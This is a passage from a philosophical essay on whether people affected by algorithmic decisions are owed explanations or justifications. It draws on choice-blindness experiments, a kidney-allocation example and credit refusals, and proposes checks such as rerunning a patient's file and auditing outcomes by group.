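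The researchers analysed 354 of these swaps. Participants noticed about 13 per cent of them at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting every case in which someone later claimed to have suspected something. In most of the other cases, people explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. Some mentioned details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Of the participants who had noticed no swaps, 84 per cent thought they would notice if somebody tried such a trick on them.

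The experiment shows that people can sincerely give detailed reasons that cannot have caused their choice, such as citing a woman's earrings when the woman they chose wore none. It also shows that an explanation's confidence and specificity are poor evidence that it is faithful, whether it comes from a person or a language model.

The experiment does not show that people usually misreport their reasons. When the researcher handed over the right photograph, the explanation may have been accurate, but the researchers had no way to check. The choices were also unimportant and partly a matter of taste, so people may not have had definite reasons to remember. Later work suggests that this does not explain the whole effect. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a survey about moral questions and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after they had answered. When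 the participants discussed their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

A manager who removes a driver is in a better position than these participants, because the decision should depend on evidence that still exists. The manager may misremember which evidence was most persuasive, but anyone can check the route, the road closures and the company's rules. Confabulation therefore casts more doubt on explanations of human decisions than on justifications of them. But if a driver suspects that the manager dislikes immigrants, the manager's sincere denial is weak evidence against it.

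### The case for a higher standard for machines

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard. They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in some kinds of situations, including some in automated transport. Uber's software differs from a human manager in ways that support their conclusion.

People are familiar with human mistakes. If a manager removes the wrong driver because two drivers share a name, it is easy to understand what happened and how to prevent it. Software can fail in less familiar ways, and describing it in terms of beliefs and desires can hide the cause. Suppose a phone loses its satellite signal in a tunnel and the recorded route jumps several kilometres. "The system thought you were overcharging" sounds like a judgement about the driver, when the useful explanation is that the location data were wrong.

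A mistake in shared software can also affect drivers across a continent, whereas prejudices and bad habits vary from one manager to another. Software is easier to test than a manager, who cannot forget a case and decide it afresh. A platform can copy the software, correct the record of one trip and run it again. It is reasonable to demand evidence about software's decisions that no manager could provide about their own, especially when that evidence is easy to get.

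This supports a higher standard of evidence for machines, but it doesn't mean that people dismissed by a manager deserve fewer reasons. Jongepier and Keymolen think the right is the same in both cases, which is compatible with checking the answers in different ways. When a manager decides, the platform can compare similar cases, examine notes from the time and ask further questions. If only automated decisions required reasons, a company could avoid giving them by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

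Such an employee would be in much the same position as the people in the photograph experiment, because the employee has to explain a choice that the software made. A reviewer can probably find something suspicious in a flagged driver's record, sincerely believe that this was the reason for the removal and write it in a letter. The platform could reduce the risk by mixing flagged and unflagged drivers, hiding the software's verdicts and having reviewers record their own decisions and reasons first. If reviewers find no reason to remove a flagged driver, the platform should ask the driver about the trips before it blocks the account.

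## An organ allocation algorithm: justifying a system that cannot be explained

A hospital with one donated kidney and 100 patients who need it has to pass over 99 of them, whereas a platform can leave a driver's account open until somebody finds a good reason to close it. The hospital may not know how its software ranked the patients, but Babic and colleagues argue that the patients could still have good reason to trust such a ranking. Their main example is Tom, who demands to know why an automated system has placed him low in the queue for a kidney.

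### Why Tom might trust an unexplained ranking

Babic and colleagues hold that an explanation must give Tom a motivating reason, the consideration that actually produced his place. The hospital could run LIME or SHAP, but these only approximate the model after the fact, so Tom would get a substitute for the real reason he expected. The substitute would not be a normative reason either, because the software does not search for moral considerations. Babic and Cohen (2024) had already argued that such methods often cannot help people plan, reveal the actual reasons for a decision or support judgements about blame.

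A justification needs only normative reasons, and people can work these out without understanding the model. They would ask how badly Tom needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, whether he could cope with major surgery, and how many years of good health he would gain compared with other patients. They might also insist that race, ethnicity and religion never count, whatever the consequences. Babic and colleagues conclude that Tom can trust the system without an explanation if it is reliable and his place fits these commitments.

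They compare the system to paracetamol, which people have taken for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust medicines because of clinical trials and the institutions that supervise them. If the public believed that the US drug regulator did not care about patients' safety, its approval would not reassure anyone.

The comparison supports relying on a well-tested system, but testing answers only part of Tom's question. A trial could show that transplanted kidneys last longer when the system allocates them, but not whether a kidney should go to the patient who would keep it longest or the one who has waited longest. Babic and colleagues can accept this, since they require a justification as well as reliability. Another difference is that someone who takes paracetamol soon finds out whether the pain has gone, whereas Tom cannot tell from his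 place in the queue whether the system has worked properly.

### The comparison with appeal courts

Babic and colleagues think appeal courts are a better comparison. In US federal courts, appeal judges usually accept the trial court's findings of fact. They ask whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound, not what really led the judge to the decision. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may favour the police too much, but the ruling can still stand if its stated reasons are good. The judge may not even know what caused the decision, as the experiments on confabulation suggest.

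However, a trial judge has heard both sides and written down the reasons for the ruling. Tom's hospital has only a ranking, so it would have to write reasons for a decision it did not work out itself. That is more like an appeal court receiving a verdict without reasons and writing the trial judge's opinion.

Babic and colleagues also allow an exception in a footnote, where they say that evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant. The cause of a decision therefore matters if it is bad enough, even when the stated reasons are sound. If Tom suspects that the system counted his race against him, his complaint is of this kind. He needs a way to find evidence for it, and a statement of good reasons for his place would not give him any.

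### What could justify Tom's place

In the most extreme version of the example, 50 white patients are in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 black patients are in their twenties and in good health. The system ranks all the white patients first, and Tom, who is black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how the ranking's results could justify it, but they consider a defence based on procedure. If the hospital had decided every place by the same random method, it could argue that the process was neutral. They leave open whether a justification should concern the process, the outcomes or both.

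The hospital can defend a decision by citing a procedure only if it followed that procedure. A coin flip, for example, can justify Tom's place only if somebody flipped the coin. A fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so Tom would be right not to believe that the hospital had held one. Normative reasons of this kind therefore depend on an explanation of how the decision was made.

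Reasons based on outcomes are difficult for a different reason: people may not know how to weigh them. Babic and colleagues discuss the philosopher Scott Robbins's objection that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they don't need machine learning. They reply that a law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test without knowing which combination of the two identifies the most talented students, and that software could find this combination.

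This is a good reply, but it leaves a gap in Tom's case. Suppose Tom needs a kidney more urgently, but another patient would keep it longer. There are good reasons for putting either of them first, and the order depends on how much weight each reason gets. If we can't see those weights in the model, a list of acceptable considerations isn't enough to show that Tom's place is right, because somebody also has to defend the trade-off between them.

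Babic and colleagues loosely base the example on continuous distribution, a US approach to organ allocation that adds up points for each patient. A hospital could explain those points more easily than the algorithm in the example, much as a lender explains a scorecard. Babic and colleagues favour readable models where these work well enough, and offer justification mainly for cases where the data are too complex for such models.

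### Putting justification into practice

Babic and colleagues think a justification can come after the decision, like an appeal, and may have to change as the results come in. They imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital treats the sickest patients first and then finds that it refuses black patients four times as often as white ones. If the white patients are sicker, the rule may still be justified. But if the hospital's tests fail to detect serious illness in black patients, the rule is not putting the sickest patients first, as it was meant to.

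The hospital could respond by treating the poorest patients first, which might even out the totals. Babic and colleagues think it would then have to tell people about the change and justify it, even if the totals were balanced.

They want people, not software, to write justifications. A program can find out what most people prefer, but a majority can be wrong, as supporters of American slavery were. They do not want a justification for every automated decision. Justifying each trade on a stock exchange would make no sense, while a patient who needs an organ might have a right to a justification. For decisions between these extremes, people could apply for a justification, as they apply for an appeal.

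Requiring reasons gives outsiders something to challenge, makes an institution reflect on its decisions, and shows respect for the person who loses out. Babic and colleagues admit that an institution can produce false justifications, and they reject using justifications merely to keep people quiet. Experiments show that reasons can reassure lay readers without helping them judge a decision.

### Two letters to Tom

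Suppose that the kidney went to another patient and the hospital accepts the view of Babic and colleagues. It could send Tom this invented letter:

> We offered this kidney to another patient. We offer each kidney to the person who would gain the most healthy years from it, unless somebody else would die soon without it. Our doctors expect the other patient to gain about fourteen years and think you would have gained about nine. Neither of you is in immediate danger. A computer program ranked the patients. We cannot tell you how it calculated your place, but two doctors reviewed the offer and agreed that it was right. If you disagree, you can ask another doctor to review your case.

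A hospital that owed Tom the reasons for his particular place would have to write something like this:

> We offered this kidney to another patient. A computer program placed you 57th, mainly because your file shows that you missed three clinic appointments last year. Without those absences you would have been fourth, which is too low for this kidney but would have given you a good chance of receiving one of the next few. We count missed appointments because patients who miss them are more likely to stop taking their medicines and lose the transplant. If you had a good reason for missing them, please tell us before we make the next offer.

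Both letters could be true. The estimates of nine and fourteen years justify giving this kidney to the other patient, but they do not justify ranking Tom 57th. If he missed the appointments because they clashed with his dialysis, the hospital's reason for counting them does not apply to him. He could point this out after reading the letter about the appointments, but from the letter about healthy years he would not know that the appointments mattered.

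Usefulness is not the only reason to prefer the more specific letter. A doctor who passes over a patient because of his religion wrongs him, even if another patient had a stronger claim to the kidney. The stronger claim makes the outcome defensible, but it doesn't change how the doctor treated him. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2023), by Grant, Behrends and Basl on proper consideration, supports a similar complaint against a hospital that uses an opaque system. A good reason that played no part in the ranking also gives Tom no assurance about the next ranking.

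Babic and colleagues would reply that the real reasons inside a complex model are not available. This objection is strong if Tom wants a full account of the computation. But the hospital could discover that the appointments mattered by removing them from his file and running the program again. This tests the model itself rather than an approximation, so it avoids their main criticism of LIME and SHAP. Knowing what made a difference is less than knowing a motive, but it gives Tom enough to reply to.

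### What an institution owes the public

People other than Tom also have an interest in how the hospital allocates kidneys. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) argue that algorithmic decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified. This test is hard to meet when organs are scarce, because someone who needs a kidney to survive may reasonably reject any argument for giving it to somebody else.

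In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018), Reuben Binns instead applies public reason, the idea from political philosophy that rules binding on everyone need justifications all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or values. The hospital could cite years of healthy life but not a doctrine that only one church accepts. This rules out some bad reasons, but it may not settle the weights, because reasonable people also disagree about how far to favour the young. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg deny that public reason gives people a general right to an explanation.

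Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that an institution that governs people must achieve good results, use its power properly under known and consistent rules, and have the right to use that power, which for Lazar depends on democratic authorisation. To illustrate why authorisation has to be public, Lazar imagines a town whose computer secretly picks 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. Because the constable cannot prove that the town granted any authority, Lazar thinks the town has failed to grant it.

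Anyone reasonably competent should therefore be able to find out whether an institution is using its power properly. Lazar thinks the institution owes this mainly to the political community, and that explaining the whole system may be enough. If there were good reasons for passing Tom over, he might often have no valid complaint of his own, but other citizens could still object if nobody had authorised the system. The comparison with paracetamol is also weak here, because an allocation system governs people by enforcing rules about who gets treatment, which a painkiller does not do.

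In *Transparency as design publicity*, Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò propose disclosing a system's goals, how its designers made those goals measurable, and how well the system achieves them. They use John Rawls's idea of procedural justice to argue that if the goals and the level of performance are justifiable and the institution applies the system consistently, every resulting decision is justified, even one based on a wrong prediction.

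That conclusion is reasonable for unavoidable errors. Suppose the hospital, using the best evidence available, predicts that Tom would gain nine years, when he would have gained fifteen. He has been unlucky, but the hospital may have treated him fairly. The conclusion is much less convincing if the program used a wrong entry in his file or an illegitimate ground, since the published goals would not have authorised either.

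Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, would judge opaque systems by their outcomes because they have no reasons to give. In a passage quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes, Taylor argues that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, and compares this to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. But the hospital, unlike a tree, can answer for its choice to use the program. Outcomes such as deaths on the waiting list could show whether that choice was good, but Tom could not learn from them whether he was in the right place on the list.

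### Górski's proposal for credit decisions

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) applies the idea of justification to refused loans. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how somebody reached a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). Nobody expects a judgment to describe how the judge's neurons fired, and Górski thinks technical explanations of AI too often give this kind of description.

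Telling a borrower that being 55 contributed 40 per cent to a refusal does not give an argument for the refusal. Górski reports that lawyers who saw the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP were unsure what to make of it. Polish judges rarely depart from expert opinions, but they still have to give reasons beyond the expert's conclusion. Górski expects a bank that relies on a credit score to give reasons beyond the score in the same way.

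A justification, on this proposal, combines the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the decision. For the loan applicant whose rent and debts use up their income, a lender could build one as follows, using invented figures:

1. **Facts:** The applicant earns €1,800 a month and pays €1,800 in rent and existing debts. The new loan would cost another €150 a month.
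2. **Rules:** The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's finances. This lender's policy requires enough spare income to cover the instalments.
3. **Argument:** The applicant has no spare income, so the policy requires a refusal.
4. **Role of the program:** The lender lists the kinds of data the program used, says why they are relevant and describes how the score affected the decision.

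The last step follows European data protection guidelines that Górski cites. The applicant can check the figures, dispute the policy and use the directive's right to express a point of view. Supervisory authorities can also examine the argument. Górski suggests that a language model could draft such justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods. Because language models invent facts, logical rules written by experts would support the drafting. This is still a plan for future research.

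These checks can show that the facts are true and the argument is sound, but not that the argument led to the refusal. In this case it did not, because the lender's model never received the rent or debts. The first three steps alone would therefore not satisfy the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". Górski's broad reading of the right to explanation includes technical explanations as well as legal justification, so a lender should not substitute one for the other. The paper is right that raw weights are useless to most borrowers, but it is too pessimistic about explanations in general, since a borrower can easily understand that two missed payments made the difference.

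The lawyers Lokke Moerel and Marijn Storm reached a similar conclusion in SCL's *Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (2018). They argue that the GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that the correlations in their models can legitimately justify decisions. They doubt, for example, that it would be acceptable to use a correlation between job applicants' choice of web browser and their later performance, even if it were accurate. In another example, somebody learns from an explanation that a decision depended on their ethnicity. They can then object, and the organisation has to show that its rule is not unlawful discrimination. Without the explanation, they might never have known to ask for that justification.

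### When a good reason hides a bad ground

Suppose that Tom never missed an appointment, and the program put him 57th because his file says that he needs an interpreter. The letter about healthy years would still be true, because the other patient would gain more from the kidney, and two doctors could honestly approve the offer. They would have no reason to notice the problem, because they were judging the offer and not why the program ranked Tom 57th.

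The reason in the letter can help reveal the problem. *The Case Against Explainability* cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's point that a reason usually appeals to a rule broader than the decision it supports. If expected years of health explain Tom's place in the queue, equally urgent patients who would also gain about nine years should be near him. If those who speak English are mostly around tenth and those who need interpreters are mostly around 60th, something else is affecting the ranking.

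| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run Tom's file again without the interpreter entry | That the entry changed his place | The same information inferred from other details |
| Compare patients to whom the stated reason applies equally | That the hospital does not apply its reason consistently | An unusual case with no close comparison |
| Ask doctors to rank patients before they see the program's ranking | A place that the doctors cannot support | A prejudice that the doctors share |
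| Compare results for whole groups | A pattern affecting many patients | One wrong decision |

Comparing groups can expose serious faults that no patient could find alone. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that used expected medical spending to decide who needed extra care. It predicted spending accurately, but black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected spending, so the program underestimated their needs. A letter to one patient would probably not have revealed this fault.

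But a clean audit may not help a patient the system has wronged. Suppose 1,000 patients are waiting for 100 kidneys, and 100 of the patients need interpreters. A fair ranking would give kidneys to 10 of those 100 patients and to 90 of the other 900, which is 10 per cent of each group. If the program wrongly passes over one patient who needs an interpreter and gives the kidney to someone in the other group, the rates become 9 and 10.1 per cent. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so the audit would not detect the mistake. Rerunning that patient's file, however, might reveal it immediately.

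The hospital should therefore audit the whole system and also test individual rankings when patients ask. It makes few enough of these decisions to test them individually. Patients would need somebody independent to choose some of the tests, because a hospital that removes only the entries it finds suspicious may never try removing the interpreter entry. If removing that entry moves Tom from 57th to fourth, the hospital should correct his place before it offers the next kidney, even though the last one went to the right patient.
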